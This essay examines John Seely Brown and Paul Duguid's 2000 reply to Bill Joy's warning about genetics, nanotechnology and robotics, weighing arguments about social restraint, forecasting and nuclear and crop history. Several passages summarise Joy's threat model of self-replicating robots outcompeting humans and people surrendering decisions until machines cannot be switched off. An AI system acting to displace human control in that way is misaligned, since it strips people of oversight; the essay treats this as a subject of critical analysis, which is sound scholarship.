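# John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid's Reply to Bill Joy on Dangerous Technology

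## Joy's warning and the reply to it

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay by Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could end the human species, and he wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied on 13 April with *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* in *The Industry Standard*, a magazine about the internet business. Brown and Duguid (2000) granted that all three technologies deserved serious thought, but they objected that Joy had left out the society around them and doubted that the most frightening machines would arrive soon.

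Joy was an unlikely person to raise the alarm. As a graduate student at Berkeley he had developed an early version of the Unix operating system, and at Sun he had worked on the Java programming language. Such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, as Markoff (2000) noted in a news report on the essay, and almost everyone in the computer industry was more optimistic. Brown and Duguid also knew the industry from the inside. Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and directed its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). Duguid was a consultant to PARC and held a research post at the University of California, Berkeley, working on the social and cultural side of education. In the same year they published *The Social Life of Information*, which their reply draws on.

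### Joy's argument

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle was answering that robots could not be conscious. Until then Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, in which Joy found a disturbing passage about humanity's drift into dependence on machines. The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's acts criminally insane but saw "some merit in the reasoning". In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. This changed Joy's mind about nanotechnology, which he had believed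 for a decade might never work, or at least not soon.

Joy's argument starts from self-replication, the ability of an organism or device to make copies of itself. He grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics under the abbreviation GNR because he thought all three shared this ability. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". Genetic engineers already work with cells, which copy themselves. For nanotechnology, Joy relied on Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which describes molecular machines that could make almost any product. The book also describes how, if such machines escaped, artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a danger specialists knew as the gray goo problem. Joy thought that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be only a small step to a robot species able to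 make evolved copies of itself. He had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying can at worst disable a machine or bring down the network, and he expected it to do far more harm in the physical world.

Joy thought the new element in biology was who could do the damage, since germs have always copied themselves. Nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, raw materials that hardly anyone could get and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. GNR would require only knowledge, which anyone can copy, rather than rare materials or large facilities. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

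Joy argued that commerce made this harder to contain. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, largely for military use, whereas companies were doing almost all the development of GNR, for products that people wanted and under pressure from competitors. Nobody, Joy remarked, makes a profit by publicising the dangers. On enforcement, he added that a government can keep military research inside a national laboratory but can hardly do the same with a technology that has a large market.

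From these premises Joy concluded that individuals and small groups would soon be able to cause destruction on a scale once possible only for states. His example was Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a disease that kills selectively. Joy added that we were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist. He also warned that a simple laboratory accident could produce gray goo without any malice.

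Robots fit this pattern badly. Drawing on Kaczynski and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Joy feared that robots would outcompete human beings for matter, energy and space, or that people would hand over their decisions one by one until they could no longer switch the machines off. That danger would come from ordinary buyers and sellers acting sensibly, not from an extremist building a superintelligent robot to kill people. It also depends much more than the plague does on machines that did not exist in 2000.

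Joy then considered ways to escape these dangers. Some people proposed colonising space, but he asked what would become of those left behind and suspected that the colonists would take the dangers with them. Drexler had suggested a nanotechnological shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that it could develop an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere itself. He argued against shields for genetic engineering and robotics in just two sentences, saying that the technologies were too powerful to defend against in the time available and that work on the defences would have side effects at least as dangerous. He needed a fuller argument here, because his next step depends on every form of defence failing. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", he wrote, by which he meant restricting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge in order to limit the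 development of technologies that are too dangerous.

### Dates and remedies

Joy expected that by 2030 industry would be able to produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, so an intelligent robot seemed possible to him by then. He thought the breakthrough to Drexler's assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years", or by about 2020. He gave no date for genetic engineering, which was already well under way. He based his forecast for robots almost entirely on hardware. He had expected the steady growth of computing power to reach physical limits around 2010, until molecular electronics persuaded him that it could continue for another 30 years. He made no similar forecast for software, and admitted that in his own work he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

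Joy gave no figure of his own for the odds of extinction. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who thought humanity had a better than even chance of surviving. Joy thought time was short, because the last step to self-replication might be small and come without warning, as the cloning of a mammal had. He saw society moving into the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes".

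Joy's remedies were more institutional than his critics tended to acknowledge. He admired the precedent the United States set when it unilaterally abandoned biological weapons. Its government had reasoned that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the country would be safer without them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 turned this restraint into international law, and Joy wanted something similar for parts of GNR. Inspectors would have to verify compliance "on an unprecedented scale", in cyberspace as well as at physical sites. Because GNR does not divide neatly into civilian and military uses, they would struggle to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, a problem that nuclear inspectors had largely avoided. Companies would have to open their research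 to scrutiny, presumably in return for new protection of their intellectual property, and Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle on colleagues where necessary, even when doing so would hurt them personally.

Joy was not confident that any of this would happen. In an interview with Markoff, he doubted anyone could rein in these developments in the commercial world, though he thought a technological species could survive if it took additional care. He also did not list the research he wanted stopped, and this omission shaped much of the argument that followed.

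### The reply of April 2000

Brown and Duguid began with the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse. By their account, protest, regulation and treaties instead slowed the nuclear industry to a crawl, and the forecasters missed this because they had tunnel vision and looked only at the technology. Brown and Duguid found the same fault in Joy. Genetically modified foods had run into boycotts within a year, nanotechnology was still almost wholly on the drawing board, and no robot could match the common sense of a five-year-old. Futurists, they wrote, like to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the first step made all the others trivial. Technology and society evolve together, they argued, each driving and restraining the other, and a warning like Joy's is part of that process because people who hear it can act on it.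 They therefore ended by thanking Joy for speaking of possible trouble ahead while his fellow "digerati", the opinion-makers of the digital world, were saying there was none.

Brown and Duguid made two arguments against Joy. The first, about restraint, is that courts, governments, consumers and protesters slow and redirect any powerful technology. The second, about distance, is that the machines Joy feared most were decades off, or lacked abilities that nobody knew how to give them. Brown and Duguid combined the two when they called the steps from existing research to Joy's disasters "extremely large" and added that nobody would take them without diversions, regulations or controls. But either argument could be right and the other wrong. Intelligent robots might arrive next year despite strong restraints, or might not work for another century even if nothing restrained their development.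 Only the argument about distance could become outdated as the technology advances. Of Joy's three fields, only genetic engineering had yet met much public resistance, so it provides nearly all the evidence for restraint, while nanotechnology and robotics provide the evidence for distance.

The reply leaves much of Joy's essay unanswered. Brown and Duguid never discussed relinquishment, and they mentioned replication only in passing, although Joy had written that people should worry most about destructive self-replication. They also grouped him with the economist Thomas Malthus and the novelist H. G. Wells as someone who "thought little about how to respond to that alarm". Joy had written at length about treaties, inspection and professional ethics, so this charge is unfair even if those proposals were hopeless, as several of his other critics thought.

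### From magazine article to book chapter

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) later reprinted the article in seven book pages. Brown and Duguid meanwhile expanded it to several times its length for *The Invisible Future*, a collection that Peter Denning edited for McGraw-Hill. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), the expanded version, keeps the outline and many of the sentences, and adds 31 notes to an article that had none in the magazine.

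Much of the new material is historical. Brown and Duguid open with R. M. Langer, a physicist who in 1940 promised household atomic power within his readers' lifetime. They expand their single paragraph on Malthus into a full example of failed extrapolation, and no longer mention Wells. They use labour statistics to test the prediction that the internet would turn employees into independent entrepreneurs. They also add a long passage on the associations and laws that Americans created in the early twentieth century, as a model for the new institutions Brown and Duguid now wanted. Finally, they fill the largest gap in the magazine version by addressing self-replication directly, arguing that whatever copies itself depends on an environment, and that people can often control that environment.

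The tone is also more guarded. Brown and Duguid now wrote that social ties do not guarantee humanity a secure future "by any means", though these ties offer its best hope. They also changed their complaint about Joy's remedies, calling them weak in proportion to the threat, which is a fairer charge. But the remedy they cited was the refusal of individual scientists to do dangerous work, and they again left out the treaties and inspections.

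### Other replies to Joy

Most of Joy's other critics mainly attacked relinquishment. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000), the philosopher Max More called it unworkable and "ethically appalling". He argued that six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies with such medical, material and military value, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If conscientious people alone gave up the research, they would disarm themselves and leave the knowledge to people full of hatred. More wanted open societies to speed up the research instead, so that they would have defences first. His ethical objection was that Joy had failed to consider the sick. Billions of people suffer from diseases that these technologies might cure, and ageing, in More's phrase, is a "serial extinction" that kills everyone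 one at a time. More acknowledged that part of the disagreement was about values. He thought mere survival an inadequate goal and would have rejected relinquishment even if it improved the odds of survival.

Kurzweil, whose conversation with Joy had prompted Joy's essay, took the dangers as seriously as Joy did. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) reported that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against critics who thought the technologies infeasible. He believed such critics assumed that the current pace of change would continue, when the pace itself was growing exponentially. This objection also applies to Brown and Duguid's argument about distance. But Kurzweil rejected the abandonment of whole fields, which he thought would drive research underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly of deadly expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. Nanotechnologists,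 for instance, would agree not to build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment, and might design replicators that had to fetch their instructions from a secure central server. He also relied on regulation, technical defences and police surveillance. It is hard to say how far this departs from Joy's position, because Kurzweil read him as wanting to halt nanotechnology altogether, but Joy had written of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies" and never specified which.

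Michael Dertouzos of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science doubted that anyone could make the choice Joy asked for. In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), he pointed out that the engineers who built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, wanted to save money on computers and had no idea what it would become. People still cannot agree whether cars have been good for society on balance, so he doubted they could judge technologies that do not yet exist. In an exchange of letters, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil replied that this was beside the point, because one need not foresee every use of a technology to see danger in a world where every college biology laboratory can make a self-replicating pathogen. Kurzweil has the stronger argument here. Ignorance about consequences is no more a reason to proceed than to stop, and Dertouzos accepted the ethical guidelines and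 regulation that Kurzweil proposed, both of which require some judgement in advance.

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher who also builds robots, criticised Joy's reasoning about machines. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, attributed the criticism to Bringsjord's deep scepticism that intelligent machines are possible. Simon (2020), in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, describes one of Bringsjord's demonstrations, in which programmers decide whether a laboratory robot holds or drops a ball that represents the Earth. Bringsjord concluded that people should fear what some of us may do with robots, not the robots themselves. If he was right, Joy's robot species is not a threat. The danger from a molecular biologist with a grievance remains, because Joy's argument about small groups does not depend on machines having a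 will of their own.

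## What the reply takes from The Social Life of Information

Most of the reply's vocabulary comes from *The Social Life of Information*, which Brown and Duguid had finished before Joy's essay appeared. Harvard Business School Press published the book in March 2000, the month in which The Register (2000) was already recommending Joy's essay to its readers as "scary stuff". Brown and Duguid wrote the book in response to people who expected computers and the internet to solve most of society's problems and sweep away many of its institutions.

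In *The Social Life of Information*, Brown and Duguid argue that information has meaning and use only through the communities, organisations and institutions in which people handle it, and that technologists tend to overlook these. One example is a colleague at Berkeley who praised the university's digital library for giving him direct access to information. He left out the publishers, editors, referees and cataloguers, and the students who were paying their way through college by scanning and shelving. Brown and Duguid thought enthusiasts easily forget such people because nobody notices them when they do their jobs well.

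Nearly all the forecasters Brown and Duguid criticise are optimists, such as Alvin Toffler, who wrote *The Third Wave*, and Nicholas Negroponte of MIT. Pessimists hardly figure in the introduction and first chapter. Brown and Duguid mention people so exasperated by bad design that they cheer when a new technology fails, and they advise readers to retreat from "exuberance (or depression)" at the volume of information. They were not writing about Joy's kind of pessimism, which concerns the survival of the species.

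### Four terms

Tunnel vision means focusing on a technology, or the information it carries, and overlooking the people and institutions around it. Brown and Duguid compare the public to passengers in a car whose driver can see only straight ahead. The driver heads directly for the destination while the passengers watch the car scrape gateposts and come close to people's toes.

People with tunnel vision produce tunnel design, which means tools that supply information but neglect everything else that made the old tools useful. The introduction's example is the hinge, which futuristic films replace with sliding doors although laptops and mobile phones depend on it. The paperless office is a fuller example, though Brown and Duguid blame it on "a logic of information" and don't use the term tunnel design there. *Business Week* predicted in 1975 that such an office was close, and five years later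 Toffler called making paper copies primitive. But printers and copiers kept getting faster, and in the mid-1980s the fax machine became essential office equipment. Brown and Duguid's explanation is that paper helps people work and think together, which a forecaster who considers only the information on the page will miss.

Endism is the habit of predicting that a new technology will end an institution or practice altogether. The book lists predictions of the end of the mass media, brokers, firms, universities, politics, government, cities and the nation-state. Brown and Duguid agreed that many particular organisations would not survive, and added that there was "nothing sacred here". They rejected the stronger claim that people would no longer need organisations at all.

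6-D vision is a way of reaching such conclusions. Its name comes from six words that futurists liked: demassification, decentralization, denationalization, despacialization, disintermediation and disaggregation. Each describes something large or connected breaking into smaller or separate parts. Disintermediation, for instance, is the disappearance of middlemen. Brown and Duguid accepted that all six trends were real and worth studying, but they objected to extending a trend in a straight line, as if nothing would resist it.

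Brown and Duguid's main example is the "Law of Diminishing Firms", which the business writers Larry Downes and Chunka Mui derived from the economist Ronald Coase. Coase had argued in the 1930s that using a market costs money, because someone has to find and evaluate suppliers, then write and enforce contracts. In his view, organisations form where they can do this more cheaply than individuals. Downes and Mui reasoned that information technology kept lowering these costs, so firms would shrink until, in theory, only individuals trading with one another remained.

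Brown and Duguid looked at what firms were doing. Government lawyers testified that 1998 would be the first year with two trillion dollars of mergers, and seven of the ten largest mergers in history had taken place in its first six months. Many involved communications and computer companies, so dying industries could not explain them all. Brown and Duguid did not conclude that firms must grow, since a law to that effect "would merely replace one linear argument with another". They also noticed that the six trends could work against each other. For example, when small middlemen disappear, a few large ones often take over their work, which centralises control.

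Endism and 6-D vision often go together, but a forecaster can make either mistake without the other. In 1938 the *New York Times* predicted the end of the pencil because typewriters were improving, which is endism without a theory of social decomposition. Someone who expects firms to keep shrinking forever without vanishing has 6-D vision but not endism.

### From euphoria to gloom

In the reply, Brown and Duguid repeated their list of six words but replaced "denationalization" with "demarketization." They kept the new word in 2001 and did not define it either time. The choice is odd because their next example, the belief that companies are dissolving into markets, sounds like the reverse. Their case against Joy does not depend on the substitution.

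The reply uses "tunnel design" more narrowly than the book does, to mean designing supposedly simple technologies that are hard to use. It mainly uses the idea to support a prediction that robots will become more frustrating. This has little bearing on Joy's fears, since a pathogen can be dangerous without being easy to use.

The larger change was in whom Brown and Duguid criticized. The book's first chapter already cites the 1950s forecasts of domestic nuclear power, but only as examples of misplaced enthusiasm. In the reply, they added the pessimists of the same period, which let them group Joy with people who had made the same mistake as the optimists but predicted harm.

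In the 2001 version, Brown and Duguid called that mistake technological determinism, which they define as the belief that technology determines social outcomes. On this view, one can look at a technology, predict its effects "and then decide whether you like it or not". Optimists and pessimists differ only in that last step. Brown and Duguid therefore called Joy's fear that the future does not need us "the ultimate example" of endism, since it adds humanity to the list of things about to disappear.

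The charge of determinism fits only part of what Joy wrote. He did not believe people had already gone too far to change course, and he proposed treaties and inspections, which a strict determinist would have had no reason to do. He also did not look at technology in isolation, because he thought profit and competition, which are social forces, were driving it. Brown and Duguid were more justified in saying that he saw nothing to restrain technology, since he paid much more attention to the pressures speeding up development than to those already slowing it down.

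### The self-employment test

Brown and Duguid wrote that determinism "is often simply wrong", and gave as an example a forecast that could be checked against official statistics. Futurists had long predicted that people would leave their firms and work for themselves in "electronic cottages". The internet should have hastened this by making it easier to communicate and to deal with strangers. Yet the number of self-employed Americans outside agriculture fell between 1994 and 1999, the first years in which large numbers of people were online. This was the first five-year fall since 1960.

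The official series supports them. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unincorporated self-employed persons in nonagricultural industries by sex, 1976-2005 annual averages* (2006), the number fell from 9.00 million to 8.79 million, and from 7.5 to 6.8 percent of nonagricultural employment. The fall in numbers is small and depends on which years are compared. By 2000 the count was up to 9.2 million, although the bureau adopted a new industry classification that year, which makes the comparison less reliable. The share is better evidence, and it continued to fall gradually, to 5.7 percent at the end of 2023 by the bureau's count.

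The test might have missed a rise in entrepreneurship, because the official figure leaves out people who have incorporated their businesses. The law treats them as employees of their own companies. But Hipple and Hammond, two economists at the bureau, report that the incorporated self-employed made up 3.5 percent of all employment in 1994 and 3.2 percent in 1999. Their share did not grow either, so the result stands.

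The futurists were partly right, however. Tran (2026), in *Is the rise of self-employment a positive sign for the economy?*, reports that American businesses without employees have grown faster than businesses with them since at least the late 1990s. Online platforms have helped by making it easier for contractors to find customers. Many of these businesses appear to be part-time second jobs, so the internet seems to have helped people work for themselves, but often in addition to a job. A forecaster who extrapolated from a single trend would have missed that outcome, much as the book warns.

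### Dangers that need no customers

The self-employment figures reflect millions of decisions. The electronic cottage could replace the office only if a great many people wanted one. Most of the book's cases also depend on many people's choices. Paper survived because office workers kept using it, and the hinge survived because manufacturers kept fitting it. Joy feared accidents and attacks, which don't depend on widespread adoption, so his prediction can come true even if only one of the world's molecular biologists is willing to make a plague.

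Joy had himself distinguished the public's unease about genetically modified food, which people seemed unwilling to accept without labels, from his own "narrower" main concern. Genetic engineering, he wrote, gives people the power to create a White Plague, whether through military action, by accident or as an act of terrorism. The consumer boycotts that Brown and Duguid cited against him therefore concern an issue he had already set aside.

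Brown and Duguid's nuclear example has the same weakness. Household reactors, which never came into use, needed willing householders, but governments could build hydrogen bombs without them. As Joy recounts, both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry by 1955.

One of Joy's fears, which he took from Kaczynski, does require adoption. This is the fear that people will drift into dependence on machines. The book is relevant here because people would have to choose the machines again and again, and Brown and Duguid give good reasons why people often prefer older ways of doing things. But these preferences offer only limited reassurance. Kaczynski argued that people would hand over decisions because the machines' decisions brought better results, and people are least likely to refuse a tool that plainly works better.

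Brown and Duguid's book contained the main premise of a better answer to the plague than consumer resistance. Joy's argument requires that knowledge alone be enough to cause mass destruction. In their first chapter, Brown and Duguid had attacked the idea that individuals can manage "with only information by their side". If information is of little use without colleagues, training and institutions, then someone who has downloaded the recipe for a plague is still far from being able to produce one. Joy also seems to show 6-D vision when he forecasts that destructive power will pass from states to lone individuals, since he follows a single trend from the group to the individual.

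Brown and Duguid never put the argument in quite this form. They came closest in 2001, when they wrote that laboratories belong to networks whose members are always watching each other, which makes an accidental or deliberate release less likely and easier to trace. In a note they acknowledged that individuals who cut themselves off from society, as Kaczynski had, can be a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole".

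This is a serious reply, but it shows only that an attacker would need help, and helpers do not always know what they are helping with. The Berkeley researcher relied on cataloguers and students who had no need to know why he wanted an article. Kaczynski's case gives some support to both sides. He was caught after two newspapers printed his manifesto and his brother recognised it, so a family tie and the press helped to stop him, but by then his campaign had lasted 17 years. An attacker with a weapon that copies itself might need only one attack.

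### What failed forecasts are worth

The book contains many predictions that failed. For example, *Fortune* predicted in 1952 that computers would abolish the job of meter reader, as did *National Geographic* in 1970 and the writer Jeremy Rifkin in 1995. But failures do not give a failure rate unless someone also counts the successes, and the book contains a few of those. Brown and Duguid mention in passing the "all-but-death" of the telegraph. They also accept that Moore's law, the prediction that a chip's computing power will double about every eighteen months, had held for the previous decade and would probably continue to hold. Joy based his date for intelligent robots on the same extrapolation.

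Even a very poor record of endist forecasts would not be enough to dismiss a forecast of human extinction. Suppose that nineteen out of twenty endist forecasts fail. An office manager who hears that paper will disappear could reasonably keep buying it, but a one-in-twenty chance of extinction would be an emergency. The record also could never include a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would survive to record it.

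Brown and Duguid largely conceded this at the end of the 2001 version, where they wrote that society cannot ignore such prophecies just because earlier ones proved wrong, and must act to prove the new ones wrong as well. The old failures can then serve only as a guide to how forecasters go wrong. Their colleague Geoffrey Nunberg had observed that forecasters tend to project forward from the moment of fastest change, without noticing other forces that may be regaining strength. A critic of Joy can look for such forces at each step of his argument, but then has to show that they are strong enough to stop an accident or an attacker, which is harder than showing that they can make a product fail.

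## The argument that society restrains technology

Joy wrote that society was entering the new century without brakes, and Brown and Duguid answered that he had failed to see them. They never set their argument out in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Technology and society co-evolve, meaning that each changes the other as it develops.
2. Social forces have slowed powerful technologies before, nuclear power above all.
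3. Similar forces already act on genetic engineering and can act on nanotechnology and robotics.
4. So the power of these technologies does not show that nothing can restrain them.

Brown and Duguid argued that governments, courts, formal and informal organisations, social movements, professional networks, local communities and markets restrain technology. Their conclusion is modest, since it leaves open whether these forces are strong enough.

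Co-evolution gives the argument less support than it seems to. Brown and Duguid write that technology and society each "drives, restrains and accelerates change in the other", which describes an arms race as well as a test ban. A note to the 2001 version mentions Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of personal computing, who also wrote of co-evolution but thought that technology was now erupting while society fell behind. Brown and Duguid objected that this view assumes technology has its own logic, independent of society. It need not, because two things can shape each other and still change at different speeds, and much of Joy's worry was about speed. The argument therefore depends on its historical cases.

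### Nuclear power

The forecasts were extravagant. Langer, the physicist who promised household atomic power in 1940, expected a reactor the size of a typewriter to run the family car and most journeys to be made by family rocket. A 1945 book predicted that nuclear engines would replace those of all 30 million registered cars within a few years, although nobody had yet built one. As late as 1974, experts predicted some 4,000 nuclear plants in the United States by the end of the century. Brown and Duguid put the actual figure at about 100, with no new ones on the way.

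In 2000 they credited environmentalists, protesters, concerned scientists, regulators, nonproliferation treaties, and worried people living near Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. The 2001 version adds less high-minded causes, such as cost, technical problems, the interests of coal and gas producers, and residents who simply did not want a reactor nearby. It also mentions a pressure in favor of reactors, which many countries built mainly because other countries had.

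The household reactor is poor evidence that society restrains technology. In a note, Brown and Duguid quote Oppenheimer, who had led the effort to build the atomic bomb, saying flatly in 1945 that nuclear units would not power cars and aeroplanes. There was no antinuclear movement yet, and nobody could make a nuclear car, so its failure supports their argument about distance instead. The 3,900 power stations that were never built are a better case, because utilities knew how to build them.

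Even there, protest was only one cause. The federal Energy Information Administration, in *Small modular reactors and microreactors under development in the United States* (2026), blames high capital costs and lengthy licensing. Licensing is the kind of social restraint Brown and Duguid meant. Cost is only partly a social restraint, since safety rules raise it but large reactors would be expensive without them.

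The American industry has stayed about the size it was in 2001. The same agency's *How many nuclear power plants are in the United States* counted 94 working reactors in March 2026, and NucNet, a nuclear news service, reports that only three new ones have come online since 1996. Worldwide, reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report* (2026), but this was only about 9 percent of the world's electricity. The share was the same in 2024, when it was the lowest in four decades, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025).

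"Slowed to a crawl" is thus a fair description of the United States but a poor one of China. Of the eleven reactors begun in 2025, nine were Chinese and two were Russian. Governments can also loosen restraints on a technology. In May 2025, according to the industry association's *World Nuclear Performance Report*, President Trump signed orders meant to raise American capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050, about four times its present level.

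Only the treaties against proliferation concern weapons, so they are the closest of these restraints to what Joy feared. Inspectors can monitor compliance by keeping accounts of uranium and plutonium, because a nuclear bomb needs one or the other. Even so, another of Brown and Duguid's notes reports that a Scottish plant had failed to account for nearly 375 pounds of uranium and that 250 pounds more were missing in Lithuania. Joy argued that inspectors would have even less to count with the new technologies.

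### Modified crops

Genetically modified crops were a stronger example in 2000 because resistance to them was in the news. The grain company Cargill faced protests in poor countries over its patents. Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds, which would have forced farmers to buy new seed every year. In the 2001 version, Brown and Duguid added European regulation, protests in India and the contamination of the general grain supply with traces of StarLink, a modified corn that American regulators had approved for animals but not for people. The grain trader Archer Daniels Midland turned away carloads of grain, and some farmers uprooted crops they feared they could not sell. Aventis, which had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, was paying hundreds of millions to deal with the contamination. A disappointed supporter of the technology told the *New York Times* that food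 biotech was dead.

Genetically modified crops have spread since 2000. Farmers planted 44.2 million hectares of them that year, according to ISAAA (2020), an organisation that promotes them. AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* reports a record 216 million hectares in 2025, nearly five times as much. China's area grew by 79 percent that year. More than 90 percent of American corn, soybeans and upland cotton now comes from engineered varieties, according to USDA's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*.

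The boycotts may have slowed the early spread of genetically modified crops. The world area planted with them grew by 44 percent in 1999, 11 percent in 2000, and 19 percent in 2001. If consumers caused that dip in growth, they slowed the technology for a year or two but did not reverse it.

Brown and Duguid wrote that social systems "shape, moderate and redirect" technologies. Of the three verbs, "redirect" seems to fit genetically modified crops best. The traits that spread were mostly tolerance of weedkillers and resistance to insects, which appeal to farmers. Scientists have also developed crops with added vitamins, which would have to appeal to shoppers, but these traits are much less common. Countries still disagree about what to allow. Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* notes that the same edit to a plant's genes can require years of risk assessment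 in one country but not in another.

The order of events in these cases matters more for Joy's argument than the totals do. StarLink was already in the grain when buyers rejected it, and people who lived near Chernobyl had little reason to worry about it until it exploded. In both cases, society learned from an accident and then restrained the technology. Feedback loops normally work this way, and they work well when the accident is survivable. Joy was writing about accidents that society might not survive, and he warned that to act rightly only at the end "may be to lose the chance to do it at all".

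### The plague and the 2001 answer

A secret laboratory has no customers to lose, so boycotts cannot stop it from making the plague that Joy feared. Brown and Duguid say little about this problem in the magazine reply, but they give three answers to it in the 2001 version.

Brown and Duguid first answer that laboratories watch one another. They add that government bodies such as the National Institutes of Health monitor risky work, that rival laboratories have competitive reasons to prevent leaks, and that much of the knowledge needed for a countermeasure already exists across the network.

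This explains well why careless scientists get caught. It explains less well how a deliberate attack would be prevented, because the people watching must be able to see the work and disapprove of it. Colleagues in a state weapons programme all know about the work and keep it secret, and someone working alone has no colleagues. Brown and Duguid wrote, accurately, that laboratories are "usually" part of such systems, but one exception is enough to support Joy's argument.

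Their second answer is public health. A germ depends on its surroundings, and people have often changed those surroundings by washing their hands, giving up spitting in public, regulating burials and tracking infections. To limit AIDS, people changed the practices that spread the virus. I think this is the best of the three answers, since it works whether or not anyone identifies the attacker.

Covid-19 tested both answers. The virus spread around the world within months and killed millions of people, although every rich country had the institutions that Brown and Duguid describe. Governments changed the environment on a vast scale by closing schools and borders and keeping people apart. Scientists shared the genetic sequence within weeks and had vaccines within a year, much as one would expect from the 2001 version. Tracing the virus to its source went worse, and years later scientists and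 intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether it had come from animals or from a laboratory. The pandemic came nowhere near destroying society, but the virus killed only a small fraction of the people it infected. The same defences would have had to hold against a far deadlier virus during the months before there was a vaccine.

The third answer is that society can build new institutions. Brown and Duguid's main precedent was the political scientist Robert Putnam's account of how Americans responded to the upheavals of industrialisation with antitrust laws and many new associations, including the American Red Cross and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. The atomic age likewise produced the Atomic Energy Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Brown and Duguid wanted people to put as much energy into institutions as they were putting into technology.

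However, they did not describe any institution they wanted, and their precedents share the weakness of the crop and reactor cases. Americans founded these associations after the cities had filled with disease and corruption, and the nuclear agencies came after Hiroshima. Joy made the same complaint about the Pugwash conferences on arms control, which began in 1957, writing that they had started about 15 years too late.

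### Warnings that prevent what they foretell

Brown and Duguid also drew confidence from Joy's essay itself, because it could be a self-unfulfilling prophecy, a warning that leads people to prevent what it foretold. Their examples in 2000 were Malthus and Wells, who "helped prevent the very future they were so certain would come about".

They gave no evidence for this, and their own later account of Malthus contradicts it. Malthus held that population grows geometrically while food grows only arithmetically. If population doubles every 25 years, it will be 256 times as large after two centuries. If food production grows by its original amount every 25 years, it will be only nine times as large. In fact the world's population grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. In the 2001 version, Brown and Duguid explain that farms became far more productive and that people who moved to cities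 had smaller families. Neither change happened because people heeded Malthus. Brown and Duguid say his warning instead provided a justification for the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century, though within the previous year they had written that his alarm helped to save people.

The magazine reply credits Wells with foreseeing that technology would crush society, but it names nobody who did anything about it.

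In 2001, Brown and Duguid instead present Oppenheimer as a judicious commentator whose warnings helped to prevent the doom he foresaw. But Joy had already told the story differently. After the war, Oppenheimer worked on a proposal to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The proposal led to the Baruch Plan, which went to the United Nations in 1946 but was never adopted. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb three years later. Oppenheimer's warnings did not prevent an arms race, though they may have helped to prevent nuclear war. Deterrence or luck may also have helped, and Brown and Duguid do not try to separate these causes.

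When a predicted disaster does not happen, either the warning worked or the danger was never real, and the only way to tell is to trace how people acted on the warning. The Y2K fault, which Brown and Duguid mention in passing, comes closer to a real example of a warning that worked. It threatened to make computers misread the year 2000. Programmers knew what was wrong, how to repair it and the exact date by which they had to finish, none of which Joy could offer for the dangers he described.

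Brown and Duguid also praised Joy's alarm while telling people that the danger was remote, and there is some tension between the two. They wrote that the steps to annihilation were "almost certainly harder to take than the steps to contain such a threat". A legislator who believes this has good reason to spend money on other problems. They argued in defence that despair also stops people from acting, so Joy's gloom risked "disarming" society. It is plausible that both reassurance and despair discourage action, but neither Joy nor his critics offered evidence about which effect is stronger.

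A warning about a distant danger can at least produce some action. Drexler wrote about the dangers of nanotechnology in 1986, when it barely existed, and the Foresight Institute, which he founded, later drew up research guidelines. But such guidelines are easy to accept while nobody is able to break them, and they won't really be tested until the technology works and someone stands to make money from it.

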